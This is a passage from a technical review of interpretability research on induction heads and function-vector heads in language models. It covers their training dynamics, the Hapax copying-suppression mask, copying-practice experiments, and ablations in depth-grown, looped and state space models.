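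- In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads came to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token, instead of the token after it. One of them no longer showed any induction pattern, but removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, on a task that the finished model got right only about 4–5% of the time.

Induction scores can therefore also fall in heads that don't become FV heads, and a head whose score falls may still contribute to induction. In depth-grown models, which start shallow and gain layers by duplication, Kapl and colleagues traced most of the strong final induction heads back to early ones.

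Some of Xu's attention sinks could be FV heads. Random tokens contain no task, so a head that summarises tasks might attend to the first token instead. It would then look like a sink in Xu's test and like a former induction head in Yin and Steinhardt's. The share of heads in Pythia 1B that attend mainly to the first token rose from 11% at 6 billion tokens to 58% at the end of training, a period that includes the rise in FV scores. Scoring the same heads on both measures would show whether any of the sinks are FV heads.

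### Two conjectures

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for the shared history, and favour the one in which induction heads are an early version of FV heads. On this account, a model first learns to copy, which gives it a basis for learning the more abstract mechanism, and some heads drop copying once the new mechanism works better. They still describe this as speculation in the ICML version of the paper.

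The best evidence for the conjecture is the heads that changed from induction heads into FV heads. The conjecture also fits with FV heads appearing later in training and, in most models, slightly deeper. Yin and Steinhardt add that removing induction heads from a finished model does little harm to few-shot accuracy. That could be because FV heads had replaced them or because induction heads had never mattered for few-shot learning. The main evidence against the conjecture is that some FV heads had low induction scores at every checkpoint. Those heads didn't need to be induction heads first, although they might still have relied on induction heads elsewhere in the model.

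The alternative is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. On this view, a converted head still performs induction but also performs other functions, so its attention spreads out and its induction score falls. This would explain why the two scores are correlated.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes heads that fit this idea. The researchers studied off-by-one addition, in which the model must infer from examples such as "1+1=3" that it should add one to each answer. The circuit they found is structured like an induction circuit, but its later heads write "+1" to the residual stream instead of copying a token. Each of these heads contributes a different part of the function. They also found signs of the same mechanism in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models.

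Yin and Steinhardt object to the combination view because removing FV heads does a lot of damage even when the ablation spares the top induction heads. If FV heads relied on also doing induction, the ones that don't do it should matter less. But the ablation spared only the top 2% of induction heads, and FV heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Many of the removed heads may therefore have had some induction ability, so this result doesn't rule out the combination view.

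### What eight checkpoints can't show

Few-shot accuracy was already improving between steps 1,000 and 16,000, when FV scores were still low, which is hard to explain by FV heads alone. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads cause this initial rise and FV heads cause the later gains. Induction heads would then matter for few-shot learning early in training, even though few-shot learning in the finished model hardly depends on them.

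The suggestion is reasonable, but over the same period the model also learns more facts and gets better at guessing the right type of answer. There may also be FV heads that the score can't yet detect. Ablating each type of head during training, for example at step 4,000, would help to separate these explanations, but Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads only in finished models.

More checkpoints would also help. Pythia has 154, which should be enough to show whether a head loses its induction pattern before, during or after its FV score rises. If the induction score fell long before the FV score rose, it would be hard to argue that the new mechanism had displaced the old one. When the public checkpoints are too far apart, researchers can retrain a small model and save checkpoints more often. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports retraining a 14-million-parameter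 Pythia-style model this way. The frequent checkpoints showed that induction scores started to rise just before the model's losses on different repeated sequences began to vary together.

However, checkpoints alone cannot show that a model needs induction heads to develop FV heads. Both types have to draw information from earlier tokens, so the same heads may be suited to both functions. Researchers have examined this kind of dependence more directly in models small enough to retrain many times.

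### A first stage that the second didn't need

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Each prompt contained two labelled handwritten characters, followed by a query character of the same class as one of them. Each class kept its label throughout training, so the model could either read the label from the prompt or memorise it.

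The model first learned to use an induction circuit to read the answer from the prompt. Later it switched to a hybrid strategy, recalling the query's label from training but relying on that label being somewhere in the prompt. Singh and colleagues could tell the strategies apart by swapping the two labels, because the induction circuit then gives the swapped label while the hybrid strategy gives the memorised one.

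The second-layer heads barely changed during the switch. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, the models behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. The change was in the first layer, where heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Likewise, a head in Pythia could lose its induction score because the previous-token heads feeding it changed, even if its own weights did not.

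The induction stage came first, but models didn't need it to learn the hybrid strategy. They still learned that strategy when trained on prompts that only it could solve. But learning the hybrid strategy helped with learning induction. On prompts that only induction could solve, a new model got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly when given second-layer weights from a model that had finished learning the hybrid strategy.

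Those weights might have kept traces of the earlier induction stage, so Singh and colleagues repeated the test with weights from a model trained only on the hybrid strategy. These also helped, but only when taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences. Earlier weights were not developed enough, and later ones were probably too specialised.

Singh and colleagues reproduced the sequence with a simple equation:

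loss = (‖A⊗B⊗C − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖D⊗B⊗C − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The lower-case letters are vectors that the model learns, the capitals are their targets, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. Induction needs a, b and c, while the hybrid strategy needs d, b and c. The two strategies share b and c, which stand for the second layer, but compete over the first layer because the last term penalises having both a and d. When μ is above zero, only the hybrid strategy can bring the loss to zero. The researchers gave vector a 20 entries and vector d 160, so a is faster to learn. In the simulation, induction appears first and then fades as the model learns d.

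If induction heads and FV heads are related in this way, a model could develop FV heads without an induction stage. But the comparison is loose, because neither strategy here is the FV mechanism and the correct label is always in the prompt.

### Learning to infer the task

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, used a task closer to naming capitals. Their model saw four items with labels and then a query item that was not among them. Three different tasks assigned different labels to the same 64 classes of items, so the model had to work out from the examples which task applied. It had two layers with one head each, followed by a perceptron, and it learned in three stages:

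| Stage | What the model uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The query only | 30–40% |
| 2 | The query and the labels in the prompt | About 75% |
| 3 | The query and the complete item-label pairs | 100% |

Labels help even without their items because they can rule out answers. Minegishi and colleagues worked this out for a simpler version with two tasks and K classes, where every class in a task has its own label. The query then has two possible answers, one per task. If one of them appears next to another item, it must be wrong for the query. With four examples, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the model has to guess, so

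accuracy = ½ + ½ × 4/(K − 1)

That is 79% for eight classes and 56% for 32, which closely matches what models limited to this circuit achieved.

In the final stage, the first-layer head combines each item with its label, just as a previous-token head does in an induction circuit. The second-layer head then attends from the query to all the labels and collects information about the task, whereas an induction head would retrieve one matching label. The FV heads that Todd and colleagues found similarly attend to the answers in the examples. FV heads may therefore use the same previous-token heads as induction heads, without having to develop from induction heads.

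The model never went through an induction stage, because copying a matching item's label was never possible. It also skipped the second stage when there were 128 or more classes, and went directly to the third when the items were very varied.

A version with two heads per layer improved smoothly, although its heads still changed abruptly. The gradual rise in Pythia's accuracy and average FV score could hide similar abrupt changes in its heads. Minegishi and colleagues also found that in GPT-2 XL, labels attend to their examples mostly in early layers, and the query attends to the labels in later ones. This fits their circuit, but they averaged over all the heads in each layer, so the result gives little evidence about which heads are involved.

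### Giving a model induction heads in advance

A more direct test would change the induction heads in a language model and then watch for FV heads. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) show in *What Survives the Reset* that changing the induction heads is feasible. They trained a 127-million-parameter model on English, reset its vocabulary, and trained it on English again. Induction heads formed sooner the second time, and in nearly the same places. Three runs from the reset model shared three induction heads, while three runs from the same random initialization shared none. The architecture and initial weights therefore don't fix which heads become induction heads.

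The head start lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 45% after 10 million words. Most of this came from the induction circuit. Copying only the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a randomly initialized model recovered 79% of the gain at 30 million words. A circuit the researchers built by hand, without copying any weights, did as well as the fully trained model. But the advantage shrank once ordinary models formed their own induction heads, falling to about 1% after 300 million words.

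Fittschen and colleagues didn't measure few-shot accuracy or FV scores. Researchers could use their method to place induction heads at chosen positions and check whether FV heads later appear there, and whether they appear sooner. Yin and Steinhardt proposed the opposite test, removing induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues have since tried something similar by training a model with little reward for copying.

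## Training a model with little reason to copy

One way to test whether a language model needs induction heads to learn abstractive tasks is to train one that barely develops them. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tried this in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, which they have since revised and retitled *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They needed several attempts to find a method that worked.

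### Suppressing induction directly

The researchers began by acting on the heads themselves. They added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ × (average induction score over all heads)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one version, the researchers measured the scores on random sequences fed to the model separately. The model learned to avoid the induction pattern on those sequences but kept copying in ordinary text.

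In another version, they measured the scores on the training text. The scores fell on both kinds of text, yet the model could still repeat random sequences. In text of the form A B C … A, an induction head attends to B. The penalised model attended to C instead, where a previous-token head could have stored information about B. A low induction score therefore doesn't prove that a model can't copy, which matters for any study that identifies induction heads by this score alone.

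Şahin and colleagues also tried resetting a head's weights to random values whenever its score passed 0.3. In a 160-million-parameter model, this produced about three times as many high-scoring heads as normal training. When they also reset the optimizer's stored information about those heads, training stalled and the scores of all the heads rose. Copying still helped the model predict the training text, so the model kept learning to copy. They therefore changed what the training rewards.

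### The loss mask

The training method, Hapax, takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. Normally, the training loss includes the model's prediction of every token. Hapax "masks" a token, or leaves it out of the loss, if it forms a pair with the token before it and the same pair has already occurred in the context.

Take the text "the cat sat and the cat slept", with one token per word:

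| Token to predict | Pair | Has the pair occurred before? | Does the token count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | the cat | No | Yes |
| sat | cat sat | No | Yes |
| and | sat and | No | Yes |
| the | and the | No | Yes |
| cat | the cat | Yes | **No** |
| slept | cat slept | No | Yes |

The model still reads the second "cat" and can use it to predict "slept", but it gets no feedback on how well it predicted "cat". If U is the set of tokens that count, the loss is

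loss = −(1/|U|) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for t in U

Şahin and colleagues describe the mask as removing the incentive to copy, but it also discourages copying, because literal induction can only increase the loss. At the second "cat", an induction head would promote "sat", which is wrong. The same is true wherever a token counts toward the loss, because the mask excludes any next token that has followed the current token before.

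Hapax is consistent with the finding of Aoyama and colleagues that induction heads form when token pairs repeat often and reliably enough, since the reliability is zero among the tokens that count toward its training loss.

### The models

The main comparison is between two one-billion-parameter models, one trained normally and one with the mask. Both used Pythia's settings, the same training text and the same random initial weights. They trained for 19,900 steps, or 41.7 billion tokens, which is about 14% of a full Pythia run. The mask removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. Some of these were parts of common phrases such as "of the", which a model can often predict without induction.

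Near-identical tokens can still reward copying. For example, "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.84. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a stricter variant that also masks a token if its pair closely resembles an earlier one. It treats two tokens as matching if their similarity is above 0.3, and masks 52.5% of the text. This low threshold also removes a lot of training signal unrelated to copying.

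To check the results, they repeated the main comparison with two other random seeds and with a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models trained on 52.4 billion tokens.

### Effects on copying and on induction heads

The researchers tested copying by giving each model 25 random tokens, repeating the first 24, and having it predict the 25th. The Hapax model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, or about a third as high. The stricter variant's was 89% lower.

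On repeated passages from Wikipedia, the Hapax model's accuracy rose early in training and then fell. The early rise also occurred on passages without repetition, so it probably came from general improvement in predicting text. The later fall would be expected if the model was learning to avoid repetition.

The ordinary model developed induction heads suddenly, and 12 of its 128 heads reached an induction score above 80%. In the Hapax model, only one head ever did, and the scores rose gradually over about 1,800 steps. With the other two seeds, eight and nine heads passed 80% in the ordinary models, compared with one and two in the Hapax models.

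Many of the remaining heads also stopped working as induction heads. In each model, Şahin and colleagues ablated each of the ten heads with the highest induction scores and measured the probability of the token to be copied. Six of the ten heads in the Hapax model had been lowering that probability, compared with two in the ordinary model.

Heads still attend to the induction position even when copying never helps. The researchers suggest that this happens because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining fragments into words, and some later heads attend to the output of those heads even before training. To test this, they took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest induction score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that responded most were among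 the top five in the fully trained ordinary model, so some heads seem predisposed to this pattern.

But a score of 0.122 is far below 80%, so this can't be the whole explanation. The mask may provide another reason to find earlier matches. Since the token that followed the earlier match is always wrong when the prediction counts, a head can help by finding that token and lowering its probability, as six of the top ten heads did.

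### Accuracy on extractive tasks

The Hapax model did much worse than the ordinary model on extractive tasks. Its average accuracy over 28 such tasks was 30%, compared with about 51% for the ordinary model. The difference was statistically significant on 24 tasks, and the ordinary model was better on all but one of those. At 2.8 billion parameters, the ordinary model was significantly better on all 28.

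Some of this follows directly from the mask. For example, the ordinary model picked out the person's name in a sentence 72.0% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the Hapax model. Names often consist of several tokens, and repeating such a name means repeating a pair of tokens, which Hapax training discourages.

The drop on choosing the first of five words is more surprising, because the answer follows a colon rather than the token that preceded it in the list, so it doesn't usually form a repeated pair. The ordinary model got 95.6% right, while the Hapax model got 17.1%, slightly worse than picking one of the five at random. Training without a reward for literal copying apparently weakened other kinds of copying too, although words made of several tokens could account for part of the drop.

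### Accuracy on abstractive tasks

The researchers tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks, 26 from Todd and colleagues and eight that involve translating a word into English. Each prompt had five examples. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the Hapax model 19.5%. The difference was statistically significant on 22 tasks, with the Hapax model ahead on 13.

The average hides large differences between tasks. The Hapax model scored higher than the ordinary model on naming capitals (42.3% to 29.6%) and on past tenses (78.2% to 55.3%). But it fell far behind on the three tasks that require reading a sentence or longer passage: sorting news stories by topic, judging sentiment and answering commonsense questions. Without those three, its average would have been 20.4%, compared with 18.8% for the ordinary model.

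The ordinary model's lead on those three tasks may come partly from copying labels, since sentiment, for example, has only two. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated all the tests with examples that never shared the query's answer:

| Type of task | Ordinary model | Hapax | Ordinary model, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
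| Antonyms, synonyms, tenses and plurals (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge, such as capitals (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentences and passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| **All 34** | **20.6%** | **19.5%** | **15.1%** | **22.1%** |

When the examples didn't include the correct answer, the two models differed significantly on 28 tasks, and the Hapax model did better on 26 of them. The ordinary model had relied heavily on copying labels in some tasks. For example, when matching musicians to one of four instruments, it got 23.9% right in the standard test, about the same as random guessing, and 0.0% when the correct instrument wasn't among the examples.

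### What excluding the answer can show

This test exposes copying, but it also puts the ordinary model at a disadvantage when there are few labels. In the sentiment task, if the right answer is "positive", every example must be labelled "negative", so even a model that makes full use of the examples might infer that the answer is always "negative". The ordinary model's accuracy on this task fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels.

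By contrast, a model that has learned not to repeat itself has an advantage when the examples exclude the right label. If "negative" has followed every earlier colon, Hapax training discourages predicting it again, which leaves "positive". Consistent with this, the larger Hapax model, with 2.8 billion parameters, scored only 28.8% on sentiment in the standard test, where the right label has usually appeared already, but 86.7% when the examples excluded it. It probably found many of those answers by elimination, so the higher score is weak evidence of its ability to judge sentiment.

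The standard test therefore favours the ordinary model, and the other test favours Hapax. The fairest evidence comes from tasks where excluding the answer makes almost no difference, such as translation, plurals and past tenses. The Hapax model did at least as well as the ordinary model on nearly all of these, and significantly better on eight of the 12 translation and word-form tasks.

Even so, the model may not be better at inferring the task. Literal induction promotes the wrong capitals, and a model that avoids repetition won't make that mistake. The results support the more modest conclusion that the model still learned these tasks with much less copying.

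The 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results. The Hapax model averaged 25.2% in the standard test, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary model. With the answer excluded, the averages were 30.3% and 18.4%. On capitals, the Hapax model scored 61.4% and the ordinary model 48.7%.

The low accuracies limit what any of these comparisons can show. In the standard test, both of the smaller models scored below 10% on 14 of the 34 tasks. Those 14 include five of the Hapax model's 13 wins, such as antonyms, where it scored 2.2% against 0.7%. A task that neither model has really learned can't show whether learning it requires induction heads. Still, the models seem to use the examples, since accuracy on most tasks was higher with five than with one.

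### The stricter mask

The stricter variant was even less able to copy, and its accuracy on abstractive tasks averaged 10.9%. It scored 0.0% on sentiment and commonsense questions. With the answer excluded, its average was 12.8%, below the ordinary model's 15.1%, although it did better on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two models differed significantly.

The drop could mean that abstractive learning fails once copying is weak enough, but it could also be because this model received feedback on less than half of its training tokens. Results on individual tasks don't suggest a general failure. The model named 29.1% of capitals correctly, almost the same as the ordinary model, and had the best average of the three models on translation, at 7.9%. Şahin and colleagues attribute the translation result to the fact that words from different languages rarely meet the similarity threshold, which leaves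 more of that training signal in place.

### Token-loss difference without copyable tokens

The Hapax model also shows how much the token-loss difference depends on copying. In the repeat runs, the ordinary models' difference rose to 0.45 by step 1,600 and then settled at about 0.42. The Hapax models' difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, so they predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. By this measure they had no in-context learning, but they were still learning to do few-shot tasks.

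Şahin and colleagues therefore recalculated the token-loss difference using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token completes a repeated pair. On these texts, the ordinary model improved gradually, without a jump. In the revised paper, they report no statistically significant difference between the two models on this measure. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to come mainly from tokens that a model can copy.

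The Hapax model had a lower loss than the ordinary model at both positions, but this doesn't show that it uses context better. It was trained to predict only these kinds of tokens, and it has learned that repeating an earlier pair is always wrong there. The ordinary model has to give some probability to a repeat. If it gives 30% to a copy that turns out to be wrong, its loss is about 0.36 higher than if it had spread that 30% proportionally among the other tokens.

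This effect is probably larger at the 500th token, because by then more tokens have occurred before and there are more false matches. That would make the ordinary model's revised difference look smaller, so the two models could score the same even if the ordinary one were somewhat better at using context in other ways.

### FV heads without strong induction heads

FV heads still developed under Hapax, as did concept heads, which copy whole words rather than single tokens. Ablating FV heads reduced accuracy on abstractive tasks more than ablating the heads with the highest induction scores, which agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's result.

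The main Hapax model bears on the conjecture that FV heads develop from induction heads. Only one of its heads ever had an induction score above 80%, so at most one of its FV heads can have started out as an induction head of that strength. FV heads may often develop from induction heads, as Yin and Steinhardt saw many do in Pythia, but they can also develop in other ways.

The timing is also evidence against a strong dependence. When the examples excluded the answer, both ordinary and Hapax models stayed below 3% accuracy until about step 3,000, then improved together. If abstractive learning required the sudden formation of induction heads, the Hapax models should have improved later or not at all. Abstractive learning therefore does not require this phase change, at least at these model sizes and this early in training.

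It is harder to tell whether some induction is necessary, because the main Hapax model kept one strong induction head and about a third of its copying accuracy, which may have been enough to help other mechanisms form. The training runs were also short. In Pythia, FV scores became noticeable only around step 16,000, and the models compared here stopped at step 19,900, so the comparison provides little evidence about what happens once the FV heads are fully developed.

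Hapax also leaves previous-token heads, the first half of the induction circuit, intact because they have other uses. These heads seem to matter a great deal for abstractive tasks. Ablating just the top two brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, but reduced accuracy less in the Hapax model and less still in the stricter variant. Şahin and colleagues conclude that Hapax training spreads the computation over more parts of the model. The result also fits the suggestion that FV heads use the same previous-token heads as induction heads.

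### Adding practice at copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, changed the training in the opposite direction by inserting short passages for the model to copy. Each passage consisted of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, each ordinary text had a 50% chance of having such a passage before it. This chance fell steadily to zero by the end, so training averaged about one passage for every four texts.

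They also trained models on passages whose second half was reversed, and on a mixture of both kinds. They compared all three with ordinary models at 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using three random seeds each. Every model of a given size had the same number of updates, so the inserted passages replaced some ordinary text.

The extra practice had a modest effect on induction scores in the smaller models. Strong induction heads appeared two or three layers nearer the input, and there were slightly more heads with a positive score among the top-scoring heads of each layer. At one billion parameters, the effect reversed:

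| Model size | Induction heads, ordinary model | Induction heads, with copying practice | Few-shot accuracy, ordinary model | Few-shot accuracy, with copying practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 3 | 5 | 5.3% | 3.8–5.2% |
| 0.5 billion | 7 | 8 | 9.6% | 7.8–10.4% |
| 1 billion | 12 | 6 | 20.0% | 14.7–15.2% |

The head counts with practice are for the kind of practice that gave the best accuracy at each model size. The accuracies cover all three kinds, on 19 of Todd and colleagues' tasks with ten examples per prompt. Practice made almost no difference on 14 standard benchmarks, such as science questions and reading comprehension. At one billion parameters, the ordinary model averaged 24.2% on these benchmarks and the others averaged 23.6–24.3%.

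Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening a mechanism doesn't guarantee that the model will rely on it. That warning is sensible, but their results give limited support for separating induction heads from few-shot learning. In the smaller models, more induction heads didn't clearly improve accuracy, but accuracy was so low that an improvement would have been hard to detect. At the largest size, the ordinary model had both more induction heads and better accuracy, as one would expect if the heads helped.

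The tasks also favour copying. Ten of the 19 require picking an item from a list, most of the others involve changing or counting letters, and none resembles naming capitals or translating. Yet training on copying didn't help even here. Accuracy at choosing the first of three items was 69.4% in the ordinary one-billion-parameter model and 52.4% in the one trained on forward copying.

The loss of ordinary training text may explain part of this. The models with copying practice were worse at predicting ordinary text at every size. At one billion parameters, their perplexity was 14.9, compared with 14.1 without the practice. The random passages also had no meaning, so text with more natural repetition might have had a different effect.

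Sabry and Belz then zero-ablated the head with the highest induction score in each layer. At one billion parameters, this lowered the ordinary model's average accuracy by 19.5% of its original value, compared with 4.0% for random heads. The models with copying practice lost 8.7–14.5%. They take this to mean that practice spread induction over more heads, making the model less dependent on any one. However, they did not exclude the top FV heads from ablation, so some of the loss may have come from heads that were both types.

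The ablation also suggests that induction heads weren't the only reason for the ordinary model's lead. Without them, it would still have scored about 16%, higher than any of the models with copying practice scored intact.

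## Tests in looped, depth-grown and non-transformer models

The 2025 comparison and the training experiments that followed it mostly used transformers in which every layer has its own weights and trains from the first step. Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations on two kinds of transformer that reuse layers. Other researchers have looked for FV heads in models with little or no attention.

### Growing and looping

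A depth-grown model starts shallow and gains layers during training. The ones in this study start with four layers, and at each growth step the training program copies the four middle layers and inserts the copies after the originals. This is how eight layers become 12, with each number showing which old layer supplied the weights:

0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 → 0 1 2 3 4 5 **2 3 4 5** 6 7

The copies start out identical but then train separately. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) introduced this way of copying in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* They found that later layers contribute more to the prediction in grown models than in ordinary ones, where many later layers contribute little.

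A looped model instead runs some of its layers more than once in each pass. The one in the main comparison runs ten layers once, the next eight twice and the last ten once. It therefore applies 36 layers but stores only 28, with about 2.45 billion parameters.

Earlier results gave some reason to expect that looped and depth-grown models learn differently from examples. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, found that both kinds gained more than ordinary models from extra examples on several artificial reasoning tasks. In one type of task, the model must find c given "a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b". The answer is in the prompt, so better copying could explain part of the gain. *SMELT* (2026) also reports that the advantage of looped models grows with the number of examples, even when the ordinary models use the same amount of computation.

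### The three-billion-parameter comparison

Kapl and colleagues trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order: an ordinary 36-layer model with three billion parameters, a model grown to the same size, and the looped model described above. They then removed 1–20% of each model's 576 heads, using ablation with exclusion as in the twelve-model comparison. For the looped model, they counted each head in the repeated layers twice, once per run.

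Eleven of the 19 few-shot tasks came from Todd and colleagues, and the other eight came from Yin and Steinhardt's evaluation. The researchers scored the tasks by F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. For example, if the correct answer is "New York City", "New York" scores 0.8.

Both parts of the 2025 result held in all three models. Removing FV heads lowered few-shot scores more than removing induction heads did, but lowered the token-loss difference less. Removing larger shares of the induction heads lowered both measures more in the depth-grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

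The two variants' greater reliance seems specific to induction heads. At most positions in ordinary text, removing FV heads increased the loss less in the variants than in the ordinary model. This doesn't fit the alternative explanation that the variants' greater use of their later layers makes them easier to damage in general.

In the few-shot test on all three models, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs only at the last token of the prompt and at the generated tokens, so every head still worked normally while the model read the examples. An induction head that helps the model interpret the examples would therefore appear unimportant. This probably favours FV heads, because the FV score also measures what a head does at the last token. In the token-loss test, the researchers replaced the outputs at every position, which may explain part of the difference between the two measures.

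### Damage at different positions

Kapl and colleagues also removed 51 heads (9%) and measured how much the loss rose at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. Beyond the first few tokens, removing FV heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads in the early part of the text, but this effect soon levelled off. The effect of removing induction heads kept growing. This makes sense, because a longer text gives induction heads more earlier passages to match.

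In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became the more important type for predicting later tokens. In the ordinary model, FV heads remained more important, even though removing induction heads lowered its token-loss difference more. Both can be true because the token-loss difference ignores any damage that is the same at both positions. If d(j) is the rise in loss at token j, then

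change in token-loss difference = d(50) − d(500)

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Heads removed | Rise in loss at 50th token | Rise in loss at 500th token | Change in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FV heads | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Induction heads | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

Removing FV heads does more harm at both positions, but removing induction heads lowers the token-loss difference five times as much. A large effect on this measure therefore shows that a head's contribution grows with context, not that the head matters more than others for predicting late tokens. The same limit applies to the token-loss results in the twelve-model comparison.

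### Smaller models

The researchers also tested variants of ordinary models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Removing FV heads hurt the variants more than the ordinary model in some cases and less in others, depending on the variant and model size. The finding about FV heads in the variants is therefore less general than the main result.

The three sizes don't show a clear trend with scale, because the models also differed in other ways. The 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 419 billion tokens, over four times as many as the largest models, and on a different mix of text. The ordinary model of that size scored higher than the largest ordinary model on nine standard multiple-choice benchmarks, 63.0% to 61.3%. The smallest looped model also started from differently scaled random weights.

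Kapl and colleagues trained each language model only once, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance. In Şahin and colleagues' ordinary models, for instance, changing only the random seed changed the number of strong induction heads.

### Tracing heads back to their ancestors

Because growth copies whole layers, Kapl and colleagues could trace each head in the grown model back to one of the 64 heads in the original four layers. The copying keeps those four layers in a repeating order, so the final model has nine versions of each original head, including the original. Twelve heads picked at random would trace back to about 11 different original heads.

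The twelve heads with the highest induction scores descended from four ancestor heads. Ten of the twelve came from two ancestors that were strong induction heads before the first growth step. The other two ancestors started with low scores, and their descendants developed induction later.

The timing helps explain this. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads begin to form after about 0.7 billion tokens with these batch and context sizes. The first growth step came after about 6.5 billion tokens, so strong induction heads had time to develop before the first copying step.

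FV heads emerged later, as they did in Pythia. The top twelve came from eight ancestors, with six of the twelve coming from just two. FV heads also recurred every four layers, but their ancestry was closer to what chance would produce.

Copying could explain why the grown model relies more on induction heads, since it finished training with higher induction scores and lower FV scores than the ordinary model. But copying can't explain the same reliance in the looped model, whose induction scores were close to the ordinary model's and whose FV scores were slightly higher. Running a head twice may make it more useful without changing its score.

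Looping also makes the ablation harder to interpret. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, compared attention patterns between runs in eight looped models. They found that heads largely kept their roles from run to run, but they checked only the last layer of each loop. If induction heads also keep their roles, a head removed in one run still does a similar job in another, so the ablation could understate how much the looped model relies on it.

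Another possible explanation is that reusing layers discourages memorisation. Kapl and colleagues trained small models to label handwritten characters, a task they could solve either from the examples or by memorising the labels. The grown and looped models stayed better than an ordinary 12-layer model at using the examples but were worse at recalling memorised labels. However, an ordinary four-layer model performed about as well as the grown one on both tests, so the grown model's behaviour may come from starting shallow rather than from copying layers.

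### State space and hybrid models

A transformer stores information about every earlier token and can attend to any of them. A state space model instead compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size state, which it updates with each new token. Hybrid models combine the two approaches.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) searched for FV heads in two state space models, two hybrids and two transformers, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used Todd and colleagues' procedure and treated parts of the state space layers as heads. Seventeen of their 33 tasks, such as naming capitals or translating words, rely on knowledge stored in the model. The other 16 involve reading a text, for example to judge its sentiment or detect hate speech.

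The table gives their scores without examples and with 16. The measure is macro-F1, which gives each possible answer equal weight.

| Model | Type | Knowledge tasks, no examples | Knowledge tasks, 16 examples | Reading tasks, no examples | Reading tasks, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transformer | 36.1 | 69.6 | 27.7 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Transformer | 24.8 | 68.0 | 33.8 | 48.6 |
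| Hymba 1.5B | Hybrid | 23.1 | 60.4 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Zamba2 1.2B | Hybrid | 25.0 | 62.6 | 34.5 | 35.0 |
| Mamba 1.4B | State space | 13.9 | 62.4 | 34.6 | 36.4 |
| Mamba2 1.3B | State space | 20.5 | 60.7 | 34.1 | 34.5 |

All six models learned the knowledge tasks from examples. Adding the top FV heads' average outputs to prompts without examples raised scores on these tasks in every model except Mamba2, where it had little effect. But removing the top FV heads lowered scores in Mamba2 about as much as in the other models.

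Wang, Tse and Zhu suggest that Mamba2 learns from examples by some other mechanism, perhaps because its heads are too narrow to hold a summary of the task. But Yin and Steinhardt found the same combination in Pythia 2.8B, an ordinary transformer, so the combination isn't unique to state space models.

In both hybrids, the top FV heads were mainly attention heads. This is striking in Zamba2, where only 192 of 2,560 heads are attention heads, but means less in Hymba, where 800 of 832 are. The experiments that added head outputs are better evidence for Hymba. Adding the attention heads' outputs raised its scores on knowledge tasks substantially, while adding the state space heads' outputs helped only slightly. Adding both still worked better than adding the attention heads' outputs alone.

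A "head" is also a much larger unit in some of these models. Mamba has one head per layer, and it is the layer's only means of moving information between tokens, so removing it is more like removing a whole attention layer than a single attention head. The cut-off used for transformers, the top 2% of heads, amounts to less than one head in Mamba.

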